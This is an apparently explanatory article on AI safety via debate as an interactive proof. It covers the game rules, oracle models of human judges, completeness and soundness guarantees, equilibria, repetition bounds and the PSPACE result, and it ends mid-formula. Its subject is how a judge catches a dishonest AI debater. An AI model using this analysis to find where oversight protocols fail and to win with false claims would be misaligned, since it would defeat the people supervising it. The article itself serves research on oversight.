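# Debate as an interactive proof: when an honest debater beats any dishonest opponent

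## Debates, judges and interactive proofs

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* and compared it with interactive proofs, a subject in computational complexity theory about how a checker with little computing power can learn the truth from a powerful party that may be lying. The comparison helps researchers prove theorems about debate, such as that under some rules, a debater on the correct side who follows a prescribed strategy is more likely to win than lose, whatever the opponent does.

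*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates its method with the example of training a language model to write legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so someone has to verify every passage. But an expert who reads a whole contract produces only one training label, and training requires many. Getting reliable supervision from a small amount of human attention is a general problem that researchers call scalable oversight.

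### The debate game

Irving and colleagues give the simplest version of the game five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

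The instruction to the judge can be as short as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". Both debaters learn by self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Once training is over, developers can stop after rule 2 and use the answer.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, however good it is, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who changes position loses.

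A complete case for either destination would cover beaches, temperatures, travel documents and every reply to every point, which is far more than a judge could read. These arguments and replies form a tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that path is evidence of which side the whole tree supports.

That only helps if strong play favours the truth, which is the central claim of Irving and colleagues. They propose that getting away with a lie is harder than exposing one. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and they describe ways it could fail. For instance, the judge may already believe Alice's false opening statement, while Bob's refutation starts from premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*,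 find the reliance on one truthful debater particularly worrying because it rests on this central claim.

Complexity theorists instead fix the rules of the debate, replace the human judge with a mathematical model, and try to prove that the truthful side has the advantage. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as protocols with rigorous guarantees of correctness. Such a proof covers only one protocol and one model of the judge, so the central claim is still a hypothesis for trained models arguing in front of real people.

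The theoretical version also simplifies the game. Instead of two rival answers there is one claim, which Alice defends and Bob disputes. Alice is on the correct side if the claim is true, and Bob is if it is false. "Honest" refers to the strategy that the protocol specifies in advance for the debater on the correct side, not to character or motive. In the papers, the debaters are usually called "provers" and the judge the "verifier".

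### Yes-or-no problems and how hard they are

To prove a theorem about debate, we must first define exactly what a question is. Theorists write each question as a string of zeros and ones and consider only questions with a yes-or-no answer. A yes-or-no problem is then the set of strings for which the correct answer is yes. Theorists call this set a language, written *L*. The language of prime numbers, for example, contains the binary string for 7 but not the string for 8. Alice defends the claim that the answer on input *x* is yes, which is written *x* ∈ *L*. Restricting debate to yes-or-no questions rules out little, because someone who wants a number or a plan can usually recover it one bit at a time through a series of such questions.

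Theorists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its input, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, up to a constant factor. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly, while 2ⁿ, which is exponential, is about 10³⁰ steps, too many for any computer to finish. Theorists therefore usually treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". The stand-in is rough, because an algorithm that takes *n*⁵⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time but is infeasible at *n* = 100.

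P is the class of problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is prime is one of them.

NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. The yes-or-no version of the problem takes a network and a group size as input and asks whether such a group exists. A list of names proves that one does, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works whenever there is none.

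PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. A program can explore the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it needs little memory even when its running time grows exponentially.

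P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but the question was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic NP problem about satisfying logical formulas needs exponential time. The theorems about debate do not assume that P and NP differ, but there would be little point in bringing in two debaters if a judge could decide everything in PSPACE alone in polynomial time.

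Irving and colleagues use the classes as an analogy for levels of supervision. When people can perform a task themselves, a model can learn by imitating them, which corresponds to P. When people can only recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip, a model can learn from their ratings, which corresponds to NP. Debate is for cases where the judge cannot recognise a good result without help, and with enough rounds it corresponds to PSPACE. They stress that this is an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

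### Proof by questioning

An NP proof is a single message. The prover sends a witness, the judge checks it, and that is the end of the matter. In an interactive proof the judge may also ask questions, and may toss coins to choose them. There is only one prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie. The judge runs in polynomial time. After some rounds of messages about an input *x*, the judge accepts or rejects the claim that *x* ∈ *L*. Chen and colleagues define the two properties that such an exchange must have:

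- Completeness: if *x* ∈ *L*, an honest prover gets the judge to accept with probability 1.
- Soundness: if *x* ∉ *L*, no prover, however powerful, gets the judge to accept with probability greater than *δ*.

The probabilities come from the judge's coin tosses alone. The input is not random, so both properties must hold for every *x*. Other definitions allow a completeness somewhat below 1.

In a simple example, Alice tells a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical pens have different colours. The friend holds one pen in each hand, puts both hands behind his back and secretly tosses a coin, swapping the pens if it lands heads. He then shows them to Alice and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, Alice is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess and is right half the time, so *δ* is 1/2. The chance that a false claim survives twenty rounds is 1/2²⁰, which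 is less than one in a million, so if Alice answers correctly every time, her friend has good reason to believe that the colours differ.

The coin flips must stay secret from Alice. If she could predict the swaps, she would answer correctly whatever the colours were, so her answers would be no evidence about them.

In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker describes these kinds of proof as forms of debate. An NP proof is a debate in which only Alice gets a turn. An interactive proof, in the form Adi Shamir used for his 1992 theorem, is a debate in which random strings replace Bob's moves. Alice sees those strings as they arrive, which the pen test could not allow. In a debate proper, Bob chooses his moves to expose Alice, and the judge relies on him for protection against a false claim. But Bob may be the one lying, so a guarantee for debate has to hold for an honest debater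 on either side, against every opponent.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists developed interactive proofs for problems with exact definitions, such as whether a number is prime. There is no exact definition of a sound contract passage, and nobody can write out the program that a careful lawyer follows in judging one. Theoretical work on debate therefore models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected.

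Formally, an oracle is a function 𝒪 from strings of some length *l* to a single bit. A program *M* can query the oracle with a string *z* at any point and receives the answer 𝒪(*z*) in the next step. *M*^𝒪 denotes the program together with its oracle. To assess a contract, *M* might query the oracle on whether each passage is sound and output yes if every answer is yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle represent other outside sources, such as search results or camera readings.

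In this model, the correct answer on input *x* is defined as whatever *M*^𝒪 outputs. A theorem about debate with an oracle therefore guarantees the verdict that people would have reached by applying their judgement patiently at every step. If all the raters share a blind spot, the oracle has it too, and an honest debater has to argue from the oracle's judgements even where they are mistaken.

The judge and the debaters can all query the oracle. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the judge's queries in practice go to a human rater, who has to be found and paid, while a debater uses its training to predict what a person would say. Protocol designers therefore try to keep the number of judge queries small, since it determines how much human work a debate requires. Reducing that work this way depends on debaters predicting human answers very accurately, and the same researchers concede that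 this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

An oracle may be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same question, or stochastic, drawing each answer independently at random. For example, a stochastic oracle might answer yes three times out of four to a question about a flaw in a scientific study. Stochastic oracles are closer to how people behave, but they make the proofs harder.

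Oracles also rule out some powerful proof techniques. The best-known theorems about single-prover proofs do not relativise, meaning that they depend on details of the computation that an oracle hides. This was a main reason for turning to two debaters.

### The transcript of a computation

If Alice only answers yes, Bob has nothing specific to challenge, so he needs her to commit to the details. She usually does this by describing a transcript, which is a step-by-step record of the computation. If *M* runs for *T* steps on input *x*, the transcript is a string *y* of *T* bits, where *y*ₜ is the bit that *M* writes at step *t* and the last bit is the output. Each bit depends on only a few others. An ordinary step reads a fixed number of earlier bits, and a step that queries the oracle reads the *l* bits of the question. For a language model that follows written instructions, the transcript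 is the text that the model produces.

A contract has three passages. Human reviewers would approve the first and third but reject the second. Alice defends the false claim that the whole contract is sound.

| Step | Rule for the step | Correct bit | Alice's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the oracle about passage 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ask the oracle about passage 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Ask the oracle about passage 3 | 1 | 1 |
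| 4 | Write 1 if steps 1 and 2 are both 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Write 1 if steps 3 and 4 are both 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three of Alice's bits are incorrect, but only step 2 breaks its rule. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from the bits she wrote earlier. She could have moved the error, for example by writing the correct 0 at step 2 and then a 1 at step 4, but she could not have removed it while still reaching the wrong output. If every step obeys its rule, the first bit is correct, so the second is too, and so on down to the output. With a deterministic oracle, any transcript that ends in a wrong output therefore contains at least one step that breaks its rule.

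Bob must name such a step, and the judge checks only that step. Checking step 2 takes one query to the oracle, and checking step 4 takes none. This saves little with five steps, but a transcript of a million steps also needs only one check, and Bob can identify the step in about 20 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. The paper's terms can be confusing, because its "debate transcript" is the full set of messages from both debaters, and its Alice argues that the answer is no.

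The judge needs little computation to check a step, but Bob still has to find the step to check. With unlimited computing power, he can redo the whole computation and compare the two versions. In 2018, Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had this much power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes as too strong an assumption.

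## Stating the guarantee against every opponent

Any guarantee for debate depends on how much computing power each debater may use. In their Definition 4.1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify these limits and what it means for the honest side to win.

### The definition

A debate protocol consists of Alice's honest strategy *A*, Bob's honest strategy *B* and the judge *V*, all of which are programs that can query the oracle 𝒪. The debate on an input *x* lasts a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both debaters send a message that everyone can read and that may depend on *x* and all earlier messages. If the debaters take turns, the one who is waiting sends an empty message. At the end, *V* outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

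Three quantities describe the cost. *A* and *B* run in time *P*_time, while *V* runs in time *V*_time and makes *q* queries to the oracle. Two thresholds, *c* and *s*, describe the reliability, with 1 ≥ *c* > 1/2 > *s* ≥ 0. The protocol decides the language *L* with completeness *c* and soundness *s* if the following hold for every input *x*:

- Completeness: if *x* ∈ *L* and Alice plays *A*, then ℙ[*V* outputs 1] ≥ *c* against every opponent *B*′.
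- Soundness: if *x* ∉ *L* and Bob plays *B*, then ℙ[*V* outputs 1] ≤ *s* against every opponent *A*′.

The opponents *A*′ and *B*′ may run for any length of time, and only the honest programs must stay within *P*_time. The probabilities come from any coins that the judge and debaters toss and from the answers of a stochastic oracle. If the oracle and the programs are deterministic, then *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest debater always wins.

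Both thresholds refer to Alice's chance of winning. An honest Bob therefore wins with probability at least 1 − *s*.

Theorists had studied a similar model, called "refereed games", since 1990 (Gutoski, 2005, *Short Quantum Games*). In a refereed game the judge talks to each debater in private, whereas in Definition 4.1 the debaters read each other's messages, so a theorem about one model may not hold in the other.

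### What "wins with higher probability" means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the definition as requiring that the honest prover "wins the debate with higher probability". This means its chance of winning is above 1/2, and so higher than its opponent's. Many verdicts can still be wrong. Their protocol for judges whose answers vary has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so an honest debater may lose two debates in five.

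The definition covers a debate only if the debater on the correct side plays honestly. If that debater doesn't, the definition puts no bound on how often the judge errs. In the contract example, Alice's false transcript breaks its rule at step 2. If Bob carelessly challenges step 4 instead, the judge finds that step 4 obeys its rule, because Alice wrote a 1 there and her transcript has a 1 at both step 1 and step 2. Alice then wins with a false claim. She wins every time Bob plays like this, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

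Chen and colleagues worry about relying on one truthful debater, and they also object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, which may not be realistic. Definition 4.1 does not require equal ability. It allows the dishonest side to be far more powerful, as long as the honest side has enough power to carry out its strategy. The worry about truthfulness still applies in full, because nobody knows in advance which side is correct. In practice, the designer needs both debaters to play honestly whenever they are on the correct side.

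A gap between *c* and *s* is essential. Gutoski describes a game in which the judge's chance of a correct verdict exceeds 1/2 by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the length of the input. A judge who ignored the debaters and tossed a coin would do almost exactly as well. It matters less that the thresholds lie on either side of 1/2, because the judge can shift them. For example, if Alice wins with probability at least 0.9 when she is right and at most 0.7 when she is wrong, the judge can overturn each of her wins with probability 3/8, which changes the thresholds to about 0.56 and 0.44.

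### One game for each input

In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the definition in terms of game theory. The judge's program *V* defines a separate game, *G*(*V*, *x*), for every input *x*. The first player chooses any program for Alice, and the second chooses any program for Bob. Alice's payoff is ℙ[*V* outputs 1], and Bob's is one minus that. The payoffs sum to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

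If *x* ∈ *L*, Alice has a strategy that guarantees her an expected payoff of at least *c*, whatever Bob does. If *x* ∉ *L*, Bob has a strategy that guarantees him at least 1 − *s*, whatever Alice does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a justification for training debaters by self-play, since the correct side can always expect the larger payoff. The guarantee shows that a good strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

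A single program *A* has to work in every game where the claim is true, and a single program *B* in every game where it is false. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* makes this explicit by choosing one prover for all inputs and all opponents, while Gutoski's definition fixes the input first, so the prover can depend on it. The two definitions are equivalent when provers have unlimited computing power, because one prover can work out the best strategy for whatever input it receives, but they differ when computing power is limited. For any single input, there is a tiny program with the right messages already written into it, so a claim that "for every *x* there is a fast honest strategy" may have almost no content.

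### Four kinds of strategy

Game theorists have several names for a good strategy, and papers on debate use most of them. In this invented game, Alice defends a false claim with a long transcript that contains one incorrect step. Bob has time either to search half of the transcript carefully or to skim all of it. The table gives Bob's chance of winning.

| Bob's strategy | Alice puts the error in the first half | Alice puts the error in the second half |
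|---|---|---|
| Search the first half | 100% | 0% |
| Search the second half | 0% | 100% |
| Skim both halves | 60% | 60% |

Either player may also use a mixed strategy, choosing among the options at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy without randomness is called pure.

- A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Bob has none. Searching the first half is his best choice against one column and useless against the other.
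- A maximin strategy makes the worst case as good as possible. Skimming guarantees Bob 60%. No mixture guarantees more, because Alice can toss a coin to place the error, and then searching either half wins only 50% of the time and skimming wins 60%.
- A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Skimming, paired with Alice's coin toss, is one.
- A Stackelberg equilibrium has a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who sees that strategy and picks the best reply. If Alice leads, she commits to the coin toss and Bob skims. He knows that she will toss a coin but not how it lands.

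The last three agree on 60% because, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, a player's Nash strategies and a leader's Stackelberg strategies are exactly the maximin ones in two-player zero-sum games with mixed strategies. This can fail when the payoffs are not zero-sum. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player who gets 1 when both move at once can get almost 2.5 by committing first. A designer who rewards debaters for anything besides winning, such as politeness, therefore has to check which kind of equilibrium a theorem refers to.

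Definition 4.1 requires a strategy that, like skimming, guarantees a chance of winning above 1/2 against every opponent. Such a strategy need not be dominant. If Alice always puts the error in the first half, Bob does better by searching there, so training him only against this Alice would reward him for abandoning the honest strategy.

Li and colleagues describe honesty in their protocol as dominant. This is exactly true for Alice, because her honest strategy wins with certainty and no other strategy can do better. For Bob, it is true up to a small error once the debaters have repeated the protocol enough times. A strategy that guarantees only a 3/5 chance of winning might not be even approximately dominant.

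### Which comes first, the strategy or the opponent?

Suppose now that Alice may not toss a coin and must always put the error in the same half. Whichever half she uses, Bob has a strategy that wins 100% of the time. Yet no single strategy of his wins more than 60% against both versions of Alice. Two statements that sound alike in English are therefore different:

- ∃*B* ∀*A*′: there is one strategy *B* that wins with probability at least *w* against every opponent *A*′.
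- ∀*A*′ ∃*B*: for every opponent *A*′ there is some strategy *B*, possibly a different one each time, that wins with probability at least *w*.

The first form implies the second, since the same *B* works against every opponent. With *w* = 100%, the table satisfies the second but not the first. A designer who has to fix Bob's instructions before meeting the opponent needs the first form, which Definition 4.1 uses. The soundness guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has the second form, with Alice as Stackelberg leader.

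The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, connects the two. Write *u*(*B*, *A*′) for Bob's chance of winning. In a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies,

max_*B* min_*A*′ *u*(*B*, *A*′) = min_*A*′ max_*B* *u*(*B*, *A*′).

Bob chooses first on the left side of the equation, and Alice chooses first on the right. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, paraphrase the theorem as saying that playing first and revealing one's mixed strategy is no disadvantage. So if every mixed strategy of Alice's loses to some reply with probability at least *w*, then Bob has a single mixed strategy that wins with probability at least *w* against all of Alice's strategies. In the table, both sides of the equation equal 60% once Alice can flip her coin again.

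If the messages have limited length, a debater has only finitely many deterministic strategies on a given input. The theorem then applies to each game *G*(*V*, *x*), provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### When strategies must be cheap

Even with finitely many strategies, the best mixture may be too large to write down. Lipton and Young show that a much smaller mixture is nearly as good. If we draw *k* strategies independently from the best mixture and play each draw with equal probability, the chance of falling short of the optimal value by *ε* or more against any one opposing strategy is at most e^(−2*kε*²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If the opponent has *m* strategies and *k* is greater than ln(*m*)/(2*ε*²), the expected number of opposing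 strategies against which the smaller mixture falls short by that much is below one, so some choice of *k* strategies comes within *ε* of the optimal value against all of them.

For example, against an opponent with 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, a mixture of about 13,900 strategies is enough to come within five percentage points of the best possible value. The mixture is therefore reasonably short, but the individual strategies may still be slow to run, and the right 13,900 may be hard to find.

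A worse problem is that if strategies are only required to run in polynomial time, there may be no best one. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) discusses a game in which Alice and Bob each secretly pick a natural number and the larger number wins. However Alice randomizes her choice, Bob can pick a number so large that she almost never exceeds it, and Alice can do the same to him. Every strategy therefore loses to some other strategy, and the minimax theorem fails because the game is infinite.

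Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, describe a version of this game in which the players compete on running time. Both players receive the same list of about log *n* puzzles, each harder than the last, and the player who solves more of them wins. Trying every possible answer to the *i*-th puzzle takes roughly *n*^*i* steps. A player with any given polynomial time limit can solve only so many puzzles, and a player with a sufficiently larger polynomial limit can solve more. If strong enough one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and very hard to invert), this zero-sum game has no Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, in polynomial-time strategies.

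The puzzle game shows that even if every polynomial-time opponent loses to some polynomial-time reply, the minimax theorem does not automatically give one polynomial-time strategy that beats them all. Definition 4.1 avoids this problem by requiring a single such strategy from the start and allowing its opponents unlimited time. The game is not a debate, so it does not refute any debate protocol.

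### Every question, or questions on average

Completeness and soundness in Definition 4.1 hold for every input, which makes this a worst-case guarantee. An average-case guarantee, such as the one for prover-estimator debate, assumes that the questions come from some probability distribution *μ* and limits only the average error. Li and colleagues accept that an average-case guarantee is enough for some purposes, because debaters trained to maximise their average win rate would still end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Their own protocol has a worst-case guarantee, so honesty is the best policy on every question.

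An average success rate can hide claims on which Bob always fails. Suppose an honest Bob always exposes 60% of the false claims in *μ* and never exposes the other 40%. His average is 60%, the same as if he had a 60% chance of exposing each claim. But someone who asks only about the 40% he never exposes will always get the wrong verdict. Users may do this simply because their questions differ from those in the training data.

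Average-case guarantees can lead to worst-case guarantees, but only under a much stronger assumption than a guarantee for one particular *μ*. Lipton and Young describe a result by Andrew Yao that treats the choice of input as a move in a game. If for every distribution of inputs there is a program that does well on average, then by the minimax theorem some random mixture of programs does well on every input. In Lipton and Young's small mixtures, the number of programs is roughly proportional to the length of the input.

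### From 3/5 to 99%

With a worst-case guarantee, repetition can make the error as small as the designer likes. The debaters hold the same debate *N* times, with *N* odd, and the side that wins more often wins overall. If the honest side wins each debate with probability at least 1/2 + *ε*, Hoeffding's inequality puts its chance of losing the majority at no more than

e^(−2*Nε*²).

For completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, *ε* is 1/10. With *N* = 231 the bound is e^(−4.62), or about 0.98%. So after 231 debates the judge reaches the right verdict with probability at least 99%, whichever side is correct. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. A direct calculation gives an error of about 0.1%, and fewer than 140 debates would be enough for a 1% error.

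By the same bound, an error of one in a million takes only 691 debates. If the honest side wins 55% of the time, reaching a 1% error takes about 920 debates, four times the 231 needed at 60%. Each debate also needs its own queries to the judge, so running 231 debates multiplies the human work by 231.

Majority voting takes more runs than necessary if an honest Alice never loses when her claim is true, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues. A single loss then proves that the claim is false or that Alice is not playing honestly, so the judge can reject at once. Even if an honest Bob has only a 1 in 20 chance of catching a lie in each run, the chance that he misses it in all of 90 runs is less than 1%.

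Repeating the debate does not help with the 40% of claims that Bob could never expose in the earlier example, because he would lose all 231 debates on each of them.

#### An opponent who learns from earlier rounds

This form of Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the debates are independent, but a dishonest opponent may remember the first 49 debates and play the fiftieth differently as a result. This doesn't help the opponent, because the guarantee covers every opponent, including one with a memory. Whatever happened earlier, the honest side wins the next debate with probability at least 3/5.

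To turn this into a proof, imagine tossing an independent biased coin before each debate that lands heads with probability exactly 3/5. Let *w* be the honest side's chance of winning that debate, given everything so far. Since *w* is at least 3/5, we can match the coin to the debate so that the honest side wins whenever the coin lands heads, and on enough of the tails to bring its total chance up to *w*. The honest side then wins at least as many debates as there are heads. Because the coins are independent, the bound applies to the number of heads, and so to the honest side's wins as well. This kind of matching is called a coupling. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses it for "almost independent" variables, and *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a general version.

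The argument requires fresh randomness in every debate. If one person judges them all and makes the same mistake each time, 231 debates may be no better than one. The number of debates must also be fixed in advance, because an opponent who could stop whenever it was ahead would often win.

Running all the debates at the same time is riskier, because an opponent can coordinate its moves across them. A single prover with unlimited computing power gains nothing from this coordination, and according to *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2012), parallel repetition with a vote "works perfectly" for ordinary interactive proofs. The same reasoning covers a plain debate under Definition 4.1, because once the honest strategy is fixed, the honest debater and the judge together act like one verifier facing one prover. But *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially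 Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) points out that the error can fall more slowly than expected if the prover's computing power is limited, or if there are two provers who cannot communicate. Protocols that question isolated copies of a debater, or that are guaranteed to work only against opponents with limited computing power, should therefore repeat their debates one after another.

#### What a verdict is worth

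A 99% guarantee does not make a winning claim 99% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how many of the defended claims are true. Suppose that only one in ten of the claims Alice defends is true, and that the correct side always plays honestly. With thresholds of exactly 3/5 and 2/5, she wins with a true claim in 6% of all debates and with a false one in 36%, so only one in seven of her winning claims is true. Running 231 debates per claim reduces the error to 1% and raises that share to about 92%.

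### A checklist for claimed guarantees

1. Check what the numbers measure. *c* and *s* in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) mean the same as in Definition 4.1, but in Gutoski's thesis they are error probabilities, so completeness 3/5 becomes a completeness error of 2/5. When Irving (2023) announced a computer-checked proof of the debate theorem with thresholds 3/5 and 2/5, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard quoted it as "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5". The figures agree if the second one is Bob's chance of winning.
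2. Write out the quantifiers in order. The honest strategy should come before both the input and the opponent.
3. Find the time limit for each party. If the theorem limits the dishonest side too, check how much more computing power the honest side needs.
4. Look for a distribution over inputs. If there is one, ask whether real questions will come from it, and do not expect repetition to correct the errors.
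5. Work out the number of repetitions from the gap, and multiply the judge's queries by it. A gap that shrinks as inputs grow can make this number impractical.
6. Identify who has to be honest for the theorem to apply, and what happens if that debater makes a mistake.
7. If there is a computer-checked proof, read the statement that the computer checked. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* warns that its result differs from the published one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the formalized ones.

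## Proving it for debaters with unlimited computing power

In the contract example, Alice wrote out all five steps of her transcript and Bob named the one that broke its rule. Nobody could write out a transcript of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so for a computation that long, Alice instead supports her claim with a few smaller claims, or sub-claims, and Bob chooses which one to dispute. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. An honest debater with unlimited computing power always wins this kind of debate.

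### The surviving falsehood

The proof requires three things of the rules:

1. Alice's sub-claims must together imply the claim they support. If all of them are true, so is the claim.
2. Every true claim that is still too large to check must have a set of true sub-claims that imply it.
3. After a known number of rounds, the disputed claim must be one that the judge can check directly.

Suppose that Alice's opening claim is false. If her sub-claims don't imply it, she breaks the first rule and loses at once. If they do imply it, at least one of them must be false, because true sub-claims would make the opening claim true. An honest Bob picks a false one, so the second round also starts with a false claim, and the same reasoning applies again. The disputed claim is therefore false at every stage, and computer scientists call a property that always holds in this way an "invariant". The last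 claim is false too, so Alice loses when the judge checks it.

Suppose that the opening claim is true. The second condition guarantees that an honest Alice can find true sub-claims, and she offers only those. The disputed claim stays true whichever one Bob picks, and the judge confirms it at the end. With a deterministic judge, completeness is therefore 1 and soundness is 0.

### Counting primes

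Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the prime numbers up to some large limit. In a small version with a limit of 16, Alice claims that there are seven primes, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she states how many primes lie in the lower half of the disputed range. The judge subtracts this number from her claim for the whole range to get her count for the upper half, so the two counts always add up to her claim. Bob then picks a half.

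| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 9–10 |
| 4 | 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 9 |

After four rounds, Alice has to maintain that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

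Alice's error in any range is the sum of her errors in the two halves, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. She could have split 7 into 5 + 2 in the first round, which would have put the error in the numbers from 1 to 8. Splitting it into 3 + 4 would have made both halves wrong, and Bob could have challenged either one. If she had claimed six primes and split each range correctly, she would have been right about any of the sixteen numbers Bob led the debate to.

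Counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes *n* rounds. The judge does *n* subtractions and tests one number for primality, which takes polynomial time. The debaters need much more computation because they have to know the true counts. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ steps for *n* = 200.

### Debate decides every problem in PSPACE

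The same halving works for any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. Suppose a program decides a language *L* within that limit. A snapshot of the program records everything that can change while it runs, including its memory and its place in the instructions. If a snapshot takes *S* bits, there are at most 2^*S* different snapshots. A deterministic program that returned to an earlier snapshot would loop forever, so one that always finishes does so within 2^*S* steps.

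To simplify the debate, we can have the program erase its memory before it answers yes, so that there is only one accepting snapshot, and then stay in that snapshot. Alice's claim that *x* ∈ *L* then becomes the claim that if the program starts in the initial snapshot for *x*, it is in the accepting snapshot 2^*S* steps later.

Alice supports her claim by naming the snapshot halfway through. That gives two sub-claims, one about the first 2^(*S*−1) steps and one about the rest. If both are true, so is the original claim, and if the original claim is true, naming the correct snapshot makes both sub-claims true. Bob picks a half, Alice names the snapshot in the middle of it, and so on. After *S* rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks by running it. If the program can query an oracle, this check takes at most one query.

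With *S* = 1,000, the computation may take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes only 1,000 rounds. Alice sends 1,000 bits per round and Bob sends one, for a total of about a million bits. Irving and colleagues describe the same debate for simulating a physical process, and add that it works only for deterministic simulations. A random process has no single correct halfway snapshot for Alice to name.

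This proves that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide everything in PSPACE. It can't decide anything more, as long as the debaters take turns and read each other's messages. To see why, consider a program that works out who wins a debate under perfect play by trying every possible continuation, one at a time:

- If the debate is over, the program runs the judge.
- If it is Alice's turn, she can win if at least one of her possible messages leads to a position that she can win.
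- If it is Bob's turn, Alice can win only if all of his possible messages lead to positions that she can win.

This can take exponential time, but the program needs only polynomial memory, because it stores only the line of debate it is currently exploring and a little bookkeeping for each message in it. Debates of this kind therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

### Alternating quantifiers

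The theorem is much older than AI safety via debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published it in *Alternation* in 1981, combining work they had presented in 1976. They studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. An existential branch succeeds if at least one of its continuations succeeds, and a universal branch succeeds only if all of them do. They proved that this computer can decide in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial memory. Their proof uses the same halving, with an existential branch to choose the midpoint and a universal branch to check both halves. Simulating a computer with memory *S* takes time proportional to *S*², which matches the million bits above.

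Existential branches correspond to Alice's moves and universal branches to Bob's. Write *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 if the judge picks Alice on question *q* after she says *x* and Bob replies *y*. With perfect play, Alice wins this short debate exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

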